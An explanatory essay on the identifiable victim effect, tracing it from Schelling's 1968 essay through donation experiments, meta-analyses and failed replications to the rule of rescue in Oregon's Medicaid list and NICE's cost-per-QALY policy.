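# The identifiable victim effect: one named person versus statistical millions

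## Schelling's six-year-old girl and Baby Jessica: identified and statistical lives

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help a particular person in need more readily than people described only by statistics. The idea goes back to "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", a 1968 essay by the American economist Thomas Schelling on how governments should value programmes that save lives. Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He predicted that strangers would swamp the post office with nickels and dimes for her. He then imagined a report that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts would deteriorate and slightly more patients would die of preventable causes. He expected few people who read it to shed a tear or donate.

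Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) opened *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, which they believed to be the first systematic study of the effect, with Schelling's passage and paired it with a real case. In October 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure fell into a well in Midland, Texas, and stuck in a bend of the shaft 22 feet down. Rescuers took 58 hours to drill through to her and bring her out, as Waxman (2017) recounts in *Baby Jessica's Rescue from a Well Capped Off a Terrifying Week*. "Baby Jessica" became famous, and her family received more than $700,000 in donations. Jenni and Loewenstein remarked that similar sums spent on preventive health care for children could save hundreds of lives, but that fundraisers find it hard to collect money for such work. They gave no calculation for the number of lives.

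The sum donated is uncertain. Waxman gives $1.2 million, and The Spokesman-Review's *World Remembers What Jessica Can’t*, written ten years after the accident, estimates $1 million or more. Jenni and Loewenstein and The Spokesman-Review both say the gifts came after Jessica was rescued. The donations therefore indicate how strongly people felt about her, but they don't measure what people would have paid to get her out.

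Schelling's girl and Jessica McClure are identified victims, particular people already known to be in need. Identified victims often come with a name, a photograph or a story, but none of these is necessary. An injured driver whom nobody at the roadside recognises is also an identified victim. The Massachusetts patients are statistical victims, people who can be expected to come to harm but whose identities nobody yet knows. The economist Kip Viscusi, whom Jenni and Loewenstein cite, pointed out that every victim becomes an identified one at some point. The difference is how much anyone knows when deciding whether to help. Strictly, the identifiable victim effect is a greater willingness to help identified victims than statistical victims with the same need. Much larger recent studies have found the effect small or absent in donations.

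### The value of a statistical life

Schelling separated the two kinds of victim for a practical reason. A government planning roads or clean-air rules has to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, and in the 1960s economists had no satisfactory way to value the benefit. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces the problem to a 1950 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation then working mainly for the US Air Force. RAND's analysts sought the best mix of bombers and atomic bombs for a first strike on the Soviet Union. They saw no way to quantify the lives of the aircrews, so they gave those lives no weight. Their calculations therefore favoured large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, which infuriated Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots.

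Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, asked in a dissertation he finished under Schelling in 1963 what the Air Force's decisions implied about the worth of a pilot. From the cost of an escape capsule for the B-58 bomber, and the one to three lives a year that it might save, he inferred a value of at least $1.17 million to $9 million per life. That figure reflected the generals' judgement. In his essay, Schelling asked "Worth to whom?" and answered that the valuation that should count was that of the people who might die. Since those people face a small risk, and few of them face a known death, the thing to value was the reduction in risk.

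The arithmetic is short. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010) has the following example. Each of 100,000 people is willing to pay an average of $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay

100,000 × $50 = $5,000,000,

and removing the risk prevents, on average,

100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 death.

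The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $5 million. Dividing one person's $50 by their 1-in-100,000 risk gives the same result. Nobody in the example has offered $5 million or put a price on a person.

Schelling confined the method to statistical deaths. He considered the worth of a particular, known person's life a moral question too "awesome" for an economist to take up, whereas people often trade money against small risks, for instance when they take a dangerous job for higher pay. Jenni and Loewenstein cite economic studies in which people would pay more than ten times as much to avoid a 10% chance of death as to avoid a 1% chance, so a value derived from tiny risks can't just be scaled up to a girl who will die without an operation. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal guidance in the United States also tells officials to make clear that the figure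 does not apply to an identifiable individual.

Analysts following the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now value a statistical life at $14.2 million, the department's updated figure for a base year of 2025. That is several times what strangers sent the McClures, even after adjusting for inflation. Schelling's contrast concerns what moves people to give, or to accept a tax, when no formula requires it. It is not a claim that governments always value statistical lives cheaply.

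### Four differences between the girl and the patients

Jenni and Loewenstein began by separating four differences between the girl and the hospital patients, any of which might explain why people respond to her.

Many of their friends and colleagues proposed vividness as the explanation. Newspapers and television supply pictures of the victim, interviews with tearful parents and live coverage of the rescue, until viewers feel they know the person. Schelling had made the same point when he wrote that "the more we know, the more we care."

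A less obvious difference is that an identified victim will usually die unless somebody acts, while statistical deaths are only probable. Psychologists have found that people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, and that they dislike a sure loss more than a gamble with the same average loss. For example, most would rather take a 50% chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for sure. If the same holds for deaths, people will give more weight to one certain death than to an uncertain number of deaths that averages one.

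The reference group is the set of people at risk, against which the number saved is compared. If 120 people are likely to die in plane crashes this year, the reference group is the millions who fly, but once a plane with 120 passengers has gone down, it is only those 120. An identified victim can be seen as a reference group of one person, who will die without help. Identified and statistical victims are then two ends of a scale, with many cases in between. Each person's risk is 0.25 when 25 people out of 100 will die, and 0.0005 when 25 out of 50,000 will.

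The last difference is timing. People usually decide about an identified victim after the harmful event (the child is already in the well) and about statistical victims before it. Acting afterwards brings blame and responsibility to mind in a way that planning ahead does not. Jenni and Loewenstein thought this might be all that remained of the effect without the differences in vividness, certainty and reference group.

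The four factors are linked. For example, a victim who is certain to die makes up the whole of a reference group, so no experiment can combine the factors in every possible way. Jenni and Loewenstein therefore wrote pairs of scenarios that differed, as far as possible, in one factor at a time.

In Study 1 they questioned 127 people: students, visitors to two university student centers and shoppers at a mall near Boston. Eighty-six rated each scenario separately, scoring the importance of dealing with the risk on a five-point scale. The other 41 saw the two versions of a scenario together and either chose the more important one or answered "equally important." They used both methods to find out whether people stood by their preferences. A preference that appeared in the separate ratings but not in the side-by-side choice would look like an unintended reaction.

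The two vividness versions described the victim of a highway accident either as "a person" or as a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. In the certainty versions, a batch of yogurt would kill exactly ten customers or, because of a rare allergy, about ten. In the reference group versions, a road safety programme would save 25 of the 50,000 people who die in US traffic each year, or all 25 who die each year at one interchange. In the timing versions, a pesticide had already poisoned somebody or was about to. The table shows how many people put the version closer to an identified victim first, how many put the other version first, and how many treated the two as equal.

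| Factor | Separate ratings: first / other / equal | Side by side: first / other / equal |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 8 / 13 / 64 | 4 / 1 / 35 |
| Certainty | 26 / 6 / 54 | 11 / 8 / 19 |
| Share of reference group saved | 44 / 13 / 29 | 21 / 3 / 17 |
| After rather than before the event | 12 / 24 / 50 | 7 / 9 / 25 |

Vividness had no detectable effect. Certainty affected the ratings, but people seem to have dropped the preference once they saw both versions. Timing had the opposite of the expected effect in the ratings, with more people favouring prevention, perhaps because the harm in the pesticide scenario could easily be avoided by not spraying the field. Only the reference group had a clear effect in both the ratings and the direct comparisons. Among those rating the scenarios, 51% put saving 25 of 25 above saving 25 of 50,000, and 15% did the reverse. Among those comparing them directly,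 the figures were 51% and 7%.

Jenni and Loewenstein admitted a confound in this result. People may have preferred the programme that saves 25 of 25 because it looked more effective, more believable or better value for money than one that saves 25 of 50,000. Also, the 25 people who will die at the interchange next year are statistical victims, just like the 25 on the roads at large, since nobody knows who they will be. The scenario therefore shows that people care about proportions, but not that proportions are the reason they care about an identified person.

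Study 2, with 121 adults at Pittsburgh's airport, first tested whether the effect existed. Participants imagined running a hospital on a tight budget. Some read that they had refused an expensive experimental treatment for a child with acute lead poisoning, and others that they had refused to pay for lead screening across the community. Each option had a 0.1% chance of saving a life, and in both stories a child then died. Participants felt more responsible when they had refused the treatment, by about 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale (p < .005). This difference reflects all four factors combined, and it measures felt responsibility rather than willingness to help.

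Tested one at a time, the factors again had little effect. Jenni and Loewenstein had made the vividness test much stronger. Participants read a news story about a man or woman trapped in a garage after an earthquake, with or without a personal description and a photograph, and answered a question about closing a busy freeway to protect the victim. The researchers described eight victims, in case the secretary in Study 1 had been unappealing. Support for closing the freeway did not differ reliably. Participants reported caring least when they saw a photograph, but this difference was not reliable either. Certainty and timing also had no significant effect.

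The reference-group test left less room for the confound than the earlier version. Every participant read about the same barriers and footbridge at the same Pittsburgh intersection, which would save two pedestrians a year. Depending on the version, these were 2 of 4 people killed at that intersection, 2 of 112 killed on the roads of southwestern Pennsylvania, or 2 of 1,700 killed in the whole state. Participants gave the project lower priority as the reference group grew, by about 0.9 of a point on a ten-point scale from the smallest group to the largest, but the result narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold (p < .06). Jenni and Loewenstein argued that their test was conservative because it did not take into account that the three averages fell in the predicted order. That is fair, but this cleaner test still gave the weaker result, from groups of 40 people or fewer.

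They nevertheless concluded that the identifiable victim effect might be wholly due to the relative size of the reference group, and suggested, not quite seriously, that "percentage of reference group saved effect" would be a more accurate name. This was awkward for anyone hoping to defend the preference for identified victims, since almost any hazard can be described using a larger or smaller reference group. Health systems have had to face the question of whether the preference is justified.

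### Holding the reference group fixed

Loewenstein himself came to doubt that proportions fully explained the effect. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) wanted to identify a victim without revealing anything about that person, because even a first name might itself attract sympathy. They therefore varied only whether the recipient of help had already been determined.

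The laboratory version was a modified dictator game, an experiment in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. Students at Carnegie Mellon University sat in cubicles in groups of ten, each with $10 in tokens. They drew cards that determined which half of them kept the money and which half lost it. Each "keeper" could then give something to one "loser", and neither learned who the other was. In one condition, the keeper drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and in the other, the keeper drew it afterwards.

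Keepers who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average (39 people), while those who had not gave $2.12 (37 people; p = .02). Nearly the same proportion in each condition gave nothing, so the difference came from the size of the gifts. When the recipient was determined, 46% gave at least half of their money, compared with 19% when the recipient was not. Small and Loewenstein count 76 students in the experiment and also 76 people giving money, although half of the players had none to give. Presumably the 76 are the keepers alone.

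The second experiment used a real charity, Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes with families who need them. At the airport, shopping centers and other public places around Pittsburgh, 234 people earned five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, then received a letter from the charity asking them to donate some of the money. The letter described four families on the waiting list without naming them. One was a single mother of four in a house with a leaking roof and birds in the attic. The letter then stated either that Habitat "has already decided" which family to house or that it "will decide". Neither version identified the family.

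The 118 people asked to help a family already selected gave $2.93 on average, and the 116 asked to help a family yet to be selected gave $2.33 (p = .05). Here the wording also changed how many people gave anything, with 69.5% giving in the first group and 56.9% in the second. Small and Loewenstein checked whether the charity seemed less trustworthy, or the family less needy, when the family had yet to be selected. A separate group of 42 students who read the letters saw no such difference.

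The 1997 account predicts that identification would have no effect in either experiment. Under either set of instructions, the recipient was one of the same losers or one of the same four families, and the help went just as far. Small and Loewenstein concluded that identification matters even when the size of the reference group does not change. A defender of the earlier account could answer that drawing a number turns one loser among five into a group of one. But if a reference group can shrink that easily, with no change in who is at risk or how many can be saved, "reference group" means little more than "identification".

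The experiments differ from Schelling's essay more than they may appear to. All four Habitat families already lacked decent homes, and the losers had already lost their money. Only the choice of who would receive help remained open. In Schelling's hospitals nobody yet knows who will be harmed, and people may feel less for a patient who has not fallen ill than for a family on a waiting list. The experiments isolate one part of Schelling's contrast, and they used small samples and produced results close to the threshold for statistical significance.

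The two experiments also left the cause unexplained. Small and Loewenstein suspected that a determined victim is easier to imagine and so arouses more sympathy. But when they asked the 42 students how sympathetic and how responsible they felt towards the family, and whether they had pictured themselves in its place, the answers did not differ significantly between the two versions of the letter. Small and Loewenstein suggested that a hypothetical donation engages the emotions less than a real one, which may be right, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

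## The appeal for Rokia: does one named child raise more money?

The Habitat letters never showed readers which family would get the house, but charities usually print a face, a name and a story. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and the psychologist Paul Slovic tested that kind of appeal in four experiments that became some of the most widely cited evidence for the identifiable victim effect. An experimenter approached people sitting alone in the student center of a Pennsylvania university and offered them $5 to complete a short survey about technological products. Each person then received five one-dollar bills, an envelope and a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. They decided in private and sealed the letter and any donation in the envelope.

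One version of the letter showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. It described her as desperately poor and at risk of severe hunger or even starvation, and promised that any donation would go to her. The other version gave facts about hunger in Africa, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children and that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. All participants also read that their money would help relieve the food crisis in southern Africa and Ethiopia, even though Rokia's country, Mali, is in West Africa.

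In Study 1, half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people typically react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics. Without the lesson, people who read the letter about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. With the lesson, the averages were $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson therefore nearly closed the gap, but mainly by reducing donations to Rokia. In Study 2, with 99 people, donations did not depend on whether the lesson described people as reacting "more" to individuals or "less" to statistics, so participants had probably not taken the lesson as a hint that individuals get too much.

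Study 3 replaced the lesson with the statistics themselves. Its 159 participants gave an average of $2.38 when the letter described only Rokia, $1.14 when it gave only the statistics, and $1.43 when it contained both. Adding facts about millions of hungry people to Rokia's story reduced donations by about 40%. In Study 4, 165 people either did arithmetic or wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby" before they read a letter. Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia, but not detectably less in response to the statistics.

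The contrast in these letters differs slightly from Schelling's because the people in Ethiopia were already hungry. Small and colleagues call them statistical victims, but strictly they were a very large group of existing victims, described only by their number.

### The explanation by emotion

Small and colleagues explained their results by distinguishing fast, emotional thinking from slow, calculating thinking. In their account, a particular child sets off the emotional kind. Calculation can weaken that response but cannot produce sympathy for a number. A lesson or a page of arithmetic should therefore reduce giving to Rokia without changing giving to the millions, and the donations fit this prediction.

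The evidence on feelings is weaker. After deciding what to give, participants in Study 1 answered five questions, such as how upsetting they found the situation and how far they felt a moral responsibility to help. Their answers did not differ significantly by letter or by whether they had read the lesson. Feelings correlated most strongly with donations among those who had read about Rokia without the lesson (.55, compared with .33 to .39 in the other three groups). Perhaps everyone felt much the same, and only this group let their feelings decide how much to give. But with about 30 people in each group, a difference of that size between two correlations could easily be chance. For Study 4, which tried to change participants' way of thinking directly, the paper reports the same test statistic for the overall effect of the arithmetic (p = .063) and for its effect on gifts to Rokia (p < .01),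 so the two p-values can't both be right.

Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, cite a 2013 brain-imaging study as evidence that brain activity associated with emotion tends to be greater for identified victims. That study, by Genevsky, Västfjäll, Slovic and Knutson, gives its conclusion in its title: "affect shifts preferences for giving." In two experiments by Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it’s not too sad*, people put in a bad mood gave more to identified than to unidentified victims, while people put in a good mood showed no such preference. Their emotional reactions to the victims followed the same pattern. If these findings hold up, emotion plays a part in the effect, but the effect also depends on the donor's mood.

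### Pooling the experiments

In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical average of separate results. They found a correlation of r = .05 between identification and helping. Converting this to a standardised difference, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, gives

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.10 / 0.999 ≈ 0.1.

In Study 1, Rokia's advantage without the lesson was $1.66. Individual gifts had a standard deviation of roughly $1.90, so the standardised difference was close to 0.9, though this is approximate because the paper does not give the spread for every group. The pooled effect is about one-ninth as large, or 19 cents if gifts vary as much as they did in Study 1. A study would need nearly 1,600 people in each group, compared with about 30 in Study 1, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

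Lee and Feeley found the effect mainly when the appeal concerned a single victim or showed a photograph of a child, when the child suffered from poverty and bore little responsibility for the need, and when the request was for money. Rokia's letter meets all these conditions. A defender of the original result can therefore argue that the low average comes from weaker appeals, and that appeals like hers do raise more money.

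Even an average of .05 may be too high, because positive results are more likely to be published (publication bias). If many small teams test an effect that doesn't exist, a few will find one by luck, and those few are the most likely to get into journals. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed Lee and Feeley's dataset in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (preprint 2023, journal publication 2024). Any correction for publication bias has to infer the missing studies from the published ones. Clues include small studies reporting larger effects than big ones, and results piling up just beyond the threshold for significance or on the positive side of zero.

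Maier and colleagues fitted many statistical models to the same results. Some of the models assume no effect and others assume there is one, and they make different assumptions about which studies go unpublished. Maier and colleagues then averaged the models' estimates, giving more weight to models that predicted the data better. They found moderate evidence of publication bias and an average effect of r = .002. The data were about 15 times as probable under the models without an effect as under those with one.

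Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who runs the blog Replication Index, objects to the method in general. The blog's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method pulls real effects towards zero twice. First, the models that allow an effect start by giving small effects a higher probability than large ones, so with weak data a true difference of 0.20 might be estimated as 0.10. The method then averages that estimate with models that fix the effect at exactly zero, which start with half of the total weight, and this might reduce the 0.10 to 0.05.

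Schimmack tested this with simulated studies whose true effects averaged 0.20 but varied widely, and kept only those with positive results. Over 100 runs, the method's average estimate was 0.065. In 31% of the runs it reported at least moderate evidence that the average effect was zero, and in 6% it reported evidence that strong for a real effect. Replication Index adds that even if the average effect were zero, particular studies could still have real effects, since positive and negative effects can cancel out.

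The simulation shows that the method can be badly wrong, but the average identifiable victim effect is probably tiny at most. Even without elaborate correction, the three studies in Lee and Feeley's dataset with the best chance of detecting a small effect found almost nothing, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, found r = .004. If the method had shrunk the true value to a third, as it did in the simulation, the true correlation would be about .006. The uncorrected average is only .05. The dispute is therefore over whether the average effect is tiny or absent, and either would be far smaller than the result of Study 1. The point about variation is harder to dismiss, because an average over many kinds of appeal is weak evidence about whether Rokia's own appeal works.

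### Testing Rokia's appeal again

Maier and colleagues also repeated the original study, and again found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, the entry for the 2006 paper in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Identification accounted for 0.0% of the variation in donations (95% confidence interval up to 0.3%), compared with 6% in the original Study 1. The replication therefore rules out an effect as large as the original, but not Lee and Feeley's uncorrected average correlation of .05, which corresponds to 0.25% of the variation. The replication also used hypothetical donations, whereas the people in Pennsylvania gave up dollar bills they were holding.

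Another criticism is that the two letters differed in more than whether they identified a victim. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that only Rokia's letter had a photograph and explained how the money would help. It also told a story about a child, while the other letter listed facts in bullet points and counted adults as well as children. Any of these differences might have produced the $1.66 difference in donations, even if people had no preference for an identified victim.

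Hart and colleagues removed the differences between the appeals in an experiment with 1,085 Americans. They used the same wording for both, except that one was about Rokia and the other about girls across Kenya. They moved Rokia to Kenya because of the armed conflict in Mali. Each appeal came with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture, so the picture no longer depended on the text. Participants had a chance of winning $50 and stated how much of it they would donate. Neither the text nor the picture had a detectable effect on the amount or on participants' feelings, which the researchers measured with the same five questions as the original study.

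In a companion experiment, 924 people read an appeal for one single mother, five single mothers, millions of them, or one mother together with the millions. Donations and feelings again did not differ reliably. Hart and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of .11 in each experiment, so they could easily have missed one of .05. Promising to share a prize also differs from giving away money one already has. However, they cite a study of real fundraising by Lesner and Rasmussen, which found no difference between letters about an identifiable victim and letters with statistics about victims.

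Moche and colleagues ran five experiments with 7,996 participants in all. They found effects on feelings in several, but no increase in hypothetical donations. In most of the experiments, a kindergarten principal asked for money to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Adding a photograph of one girl changed the average donation from $72.64 to $64.20, but the difference was not reliable. In the next experiment, some people also read that she was Laura, aged four, who liked the kindergarten because it had toys she did not have at home. They offered an average of $97.52, compared with $78.97 with neither photograph nor story and $65.43 with only the photograph. These differences were not significant, but a separate group of readers reported more distress after reading about Laura than after reading the plainer versions.

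The researchers then tried to strengthen the effect by asking readers to vividly imagine a child who gets no present on Christmas Day, including the child's face and any sounds in the room. This increased distress and sympathy but not donations. Finally, they borrowed material on childhood cancer that had increased donations in earlier research. Some participants read general information about a hospital's work, and others read a letter from the parents of a girl who had died. The letter caused more distress but lowered the average donation from $70.70 to $55.51.

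That reversal may have occurred simply because the girl in the letter was dead and the money would go to 20 other children about whom readers learned very little. The kindergarten experiments also don't isolate identification in the strict sense, because in every version the 20 children were particular children already known to be in need. The experiments varied how much donors knew about one of them. Read this way, they agree with Jenni and Loewenstein, who found in 1997 that vividness had no detectable effect, and they are not evidence against the 2003 finding about determined and undetermined recipients.

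They are more damaging to the explanation by emotion. The appeals did stir people, but the extra distress did not bring in more money. That makes it hard to dismiss the results on the ground that hypothetical gifts don't stir people enough, as Small and Loewenstein once suggested about their own questionnaire. However, in the Christmas experiment with the mental pictures, people who rated their feelings before naming a sum offered $59.53 on average, compared with $46.18 for those who named the sum first. Drawing attention to donors' feelings seems to have raised donations whether or not the appeal singled out a child.

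A much simpler change, called "unit asking", worked better than any photograph. In this method, which Hsee and colleagues introduced in 2013, the fundraiser first asks how much someone would give to one child and then how much they would give to the whole group. In the first Christmas experiment, asking about one child first raised the average donation for the 20 children from $47.09 to $89.92. It had a similar effect in the other experiments that used it, with or without identifying details. It also made people more sensitive to the number of children. People who were asked about one child first offered $62.92 when the kindergarten had 20 poor children and $203.67 when it had 200, while those who were not asked did not offer reliably more for 200. All these donations were hypothetical, but Hsee and colleagues also found the effect with real ones.

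### One identified patient or three unidentified ones

Unit asking makes a donor think about one child and the whole group together. Most experiments on identified victims instead use separate evaluation, in which each person judges one option alone. In joint evaluation, people judge two options side by side, and this can reverse their preference. In a 1996 experiment by Hsee, people who saw only one dictionary were willing to pay more if it was pristine than if it had twice as many entries but a torn cover. People who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one. A torn cover is obviously a defect, but few people can tell whether a dictionary has a lot of entries without another to compare it with.

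Erlandsson (2021) applied this to medical projects in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*. The two experiments covered childhood cancer (845 participants) and COVID-19 (1,135 participants). Some participants rated a single project from 0 to 100, some rated two projects side by side, and some had to choose which of two would go ahead. The table compares projects that would treat one identified patient with projects that would treat three unidentified patients for the same money.

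| | Childhood cancer: one identified / three unidentified | COVID-19: one identified / three unidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, judged separately | 80 / 80 | 56 / 60 |
| Average rating, judged side by side | 63 / 87 | 49 / 77 |
| Share choosing each project | 13% / 87% | 13% / 87% |

Almost nobody who could see both projects wanted to save fewer people because one of them was identified. When both projects would treat three patients, however, 73% chose the identified patients in the cancer experiment and 65% did in the COVID-19 experiment. Even this preference was mild, since most participants who could divide money between the two equal projects split it evenly (45 of 64 in the cancer experiment and 59 of 89 in the COVID-19 experiment).

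People who judged a project alone had no other number of patients to compare it with. In the cancer experiment, they gave a project to treat three identified children 87 points. They rated it about seven points lower when it would treat only one identified child, and about eight points lower when it would treat three children without identifying details. The details therefore raised ratings roughly as much as treating two more children did. But when Erlandsson asked the same people what share of a budget the project should get, the details made no reliable difference.

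## The rule of rescue in Oregon and England: should identified people come first?

Health services have to choose between identified and unidentified patients, as the people in Erlandsson's experiments did, but they rarely see the two options side by side. The public can see the sick person, perhaps on television, while the people who would benefit from spending the money elsewhere may not yet know they are at risk.

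The medical ethicist Albert Jonsen named the rule of rescue in a 1986 essay, "Bentham in a Box". The rule is the felt duty to save an identified person in immediate danger, whatever the cost. Jonsen compared transplant teams and artificial hearts to ropes thrown to drowning people. He thought the duty was morally important but close to a compulsion, and he doubted that even a convinced utilitarian could keep it out of decisions about medical technology.

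### Coby Howard and Oregon's priority list

In July 1987 Oregon's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for poor people, stopped paying for bone marrow, heart, liver and pancreas transplants. It still covered kidney and cornea transplants, which cost less and usually succeed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Transplant for Coby* (1987), an estimated 34 transplants that year would have cost about $2.2 million, or about $65,000 each. The state moved the money into four programmes that served more people, including one to provide prenatal care for 1,500 women.

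Coby Howard was a seven-year-old from the Portland area with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. In November 1987 his doctor told his unemployed mother that he qualified for a bone marrow transplant if she could raise $100,000 in three weeks. She understood that the transplant would give him a 50% chance of living, though a doctor at the transplant hospital put the figure closer to 20%. Churches, high schools and a machine shop raised money, and Coby coloured in squares on a chart as the total rose. They had collected $70,000 by 25 November, the date set for the operation. By then the leukaemia had returned, and Coby died on 2 December.

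His death became a symbol of the harm the state's decision could do, but a lack of money did not directly cause it. His mother said that he could not have had the transplant even with the full sum, because doctors first had to get the cancer back into remission. She gave the $70,000 raised for him to Twila Bozeman, a 21-year-old with Hodgkin's disease who was also affected by the decision.

John Kitzhaber, a physician who was then president of the state senate, drew a different lesson from the case. Many poor Oregonians had no health insurance, so he wanted the state to cover all of them and limit which treatments it paid for. In 1990 a commission produced a draft list ranking more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness. To score each pair, the commission multiplied the improvement in quality of life, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the number of years the improvement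 would last, then divided the cost of the treatment by the result.

David Hadorn, a physician and health-policy researcher, showed what went wrong in "Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon", a 1991 article in the medical journal *JAMA*. Capping a tooth cost about $38 and brought an improvement of 0.08 for four years. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can kill the woman, cost about $4,015 and brought an improvement of 0.71 for 48 years. The scores were

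tooth cap: 38 / (0.08 × 4) ≈ $119 per quality-adjusted year

surgery: 4,015 / (0.71 × 48) ≈ $118 per quality-adjusted year.

The two treatments were next to each other on the list. By this measure, 105 tooth caps do about as much good as saving a woman's life and cost about the same. Tooth capping also ranked above removing an inflamed appendix. Hadorn concluded that ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness had conflicted with the rule of rescue, because people won't stand by when a treatment could save somebody whose life is visibly in danger.

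The commission rebuilt the list around 17 categories of treatment. It put treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Treatments that do little or nothing to improve quality of life came last. The commissioners ranked treatments within each category using data on outcomes and their own sense of what was reasonable. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992, saying it discriminated against people with disabilities, and approved a revised version the following year.

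Hadorn's explanation fits Coby Howard's case better than it fits the list. When the commissioners moved appendix operations up the list, nobody knew who would get appendicitis, so the people they favoured were statistical victims. They had decided that a very large benefit to one person outweighs small benefits to a hundred, whoever the people are. Poor data may also explain part of the problem. If a tooth cap had really cost $76, its score would have doubled and it would have ranked well below the surgery.

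### NICE's rules on severity and rare diseases

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service must fund. It compares them by cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year in full health or a longer period in poorer health. In 2006 it asked its Citizens Council, a panel of the public, whether it should also consider the rule of rescue. The NICE Citizens Council's *Rule of rescue* (2006) records that 21 of the 27 members said NICE should not reject the rule completely. But they found the term unhelpful, replaced it with "exceptional case", and listed questions to ask first, such as whether the patient has a good chance of living longer and whether the cost is prohibitive. The other six opposed any exceptions, arguing that the health service has no duty to save life at any cost.

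NICE overruled the majority two years later. According to The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much*, NICE's clinical director, Peter Littlejohns, said a formal rule was unnecessary because the institute could already recommend treatments above its normal cost limit in exceptional cases. The chairman of the British Medical Association's ethics committee objected, asking what it mattered if "you waste a few pounds" while doing your best for humanity. NICE answered that the same money might pay for another patient's treatment. NICE's *Our principles* still states that the institute "cannot apply the 'rule of rescue'" because its decisions must also cover people "who are not known and not represented."

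In April 2026, following a government decision, NICE's standard cost-effectiveness range rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. NICE expects this to add three to five medicines a year to the roughly 70 it already recommends. Economists estimate that the health service can gain a QALY for about £13,000 by spending more on its existing care. A medicine that costs £35,000 per QALY therefore displaces about 2.7 QALYs elsewhere for each one it provides (35,000 / 13,000). Drug manufacturers say 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher limits (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The people who lose are much harder to count, because NICE does not have full information about the care that new medicines displace.

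NICE also gives extra weight to severe illness. Its manual (NICE, 2022, last updated in March 2026) defines severity as the future health that patients lose under current treatment. Suppose people of a certain age can normally expect 20 more QALYs, but patients with a certain disease can expect only 2. The absolute shortfall is 18 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 18/20 = 0.9. A proportional shortfall of 0.9 gives a weight of 1.2, an absolute shortfall of 18 gives 1.7, and the committee may apply the higher one. At that weight, a medicine that costs £59,500 per QALY is treated as if it cost £35,000. Separately, a new method of measuring quality of life may also favour drugs that extend life. Writing for the drug industry's trade body, Lamb (2026) warned in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that the method could restrict access to medicines that improve patients' lives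 without lengthening them.

NICE's most generous terms are for very rare diseases. Its *Highly specialised technologies* criteria require that a disease affect no more than 1 in 50,000 people in England and be lifelong and severely debilitating. No more than 300 people may be eligible for the medicine. It must also be innovative and likely to help substantially where existing care is inadequate. The normal limit is then £100,000 per QALY. If the medicine gives each patient more than 10 extra QALYs, the committee applies a weight that rises to 3 at 30 QALYs, so the limit can reach £300,000. At that price, each QALY gained displaces about 23 QALYs elsewhere. NICE openly accepts an "inevitable reduction in overall health gain" and justifies it by the severity of the diseases and the difficulty of researching them.

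This looks much like the rule of rescue, since the patients are few and some of them describe their lives to the committee that will decide. NICE approved all of the first 13 drugs it appraised on these terms. Yet the criteria exclude a medicine made for one person's unique genetic profile, even though its only patient is clearly identified, and they cover people who have not been born. NICE favours severe illness in small groups, where patients are often but not always identified. *Public healthcare resource allocation and the Rule of Rescue* (2008) makes a similar distinction, allowing exceptions for identified individuals in clinical decisions but not for unidentified groups in national policy.

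### One patient or five expected deaths

Whether identification should count in its own right is easier to judge when the numbers are fixed. Suppose that a sum of money can save one identified patient who will otherwise die. The same sum could instead remove a 5-in-a-million risk of death from each of a million people. On average this prevents

1,000,000 × 5/1,000,000 = 5 deaths.

If each person's risk is independent, the chance that at most one of them would die from it is about 4%. Uncertainty about the number of deaths is therefore a weak reason to choose the patient.

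If every death matters equally, five outweigh one. In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick defends a contractualist view, which asks whether a choice can be justified to each person separately. He compares what each person stands to lose, given the risks they face before anyone knows the outcome. The patient faces certain death, while each of the million faces at most a 5-in-a-million chance of dying, so the patient's claim is at least 200,000 times as strong as any of theirs. Frick's view doesn't add the million small claims together, because no single person holds them all.

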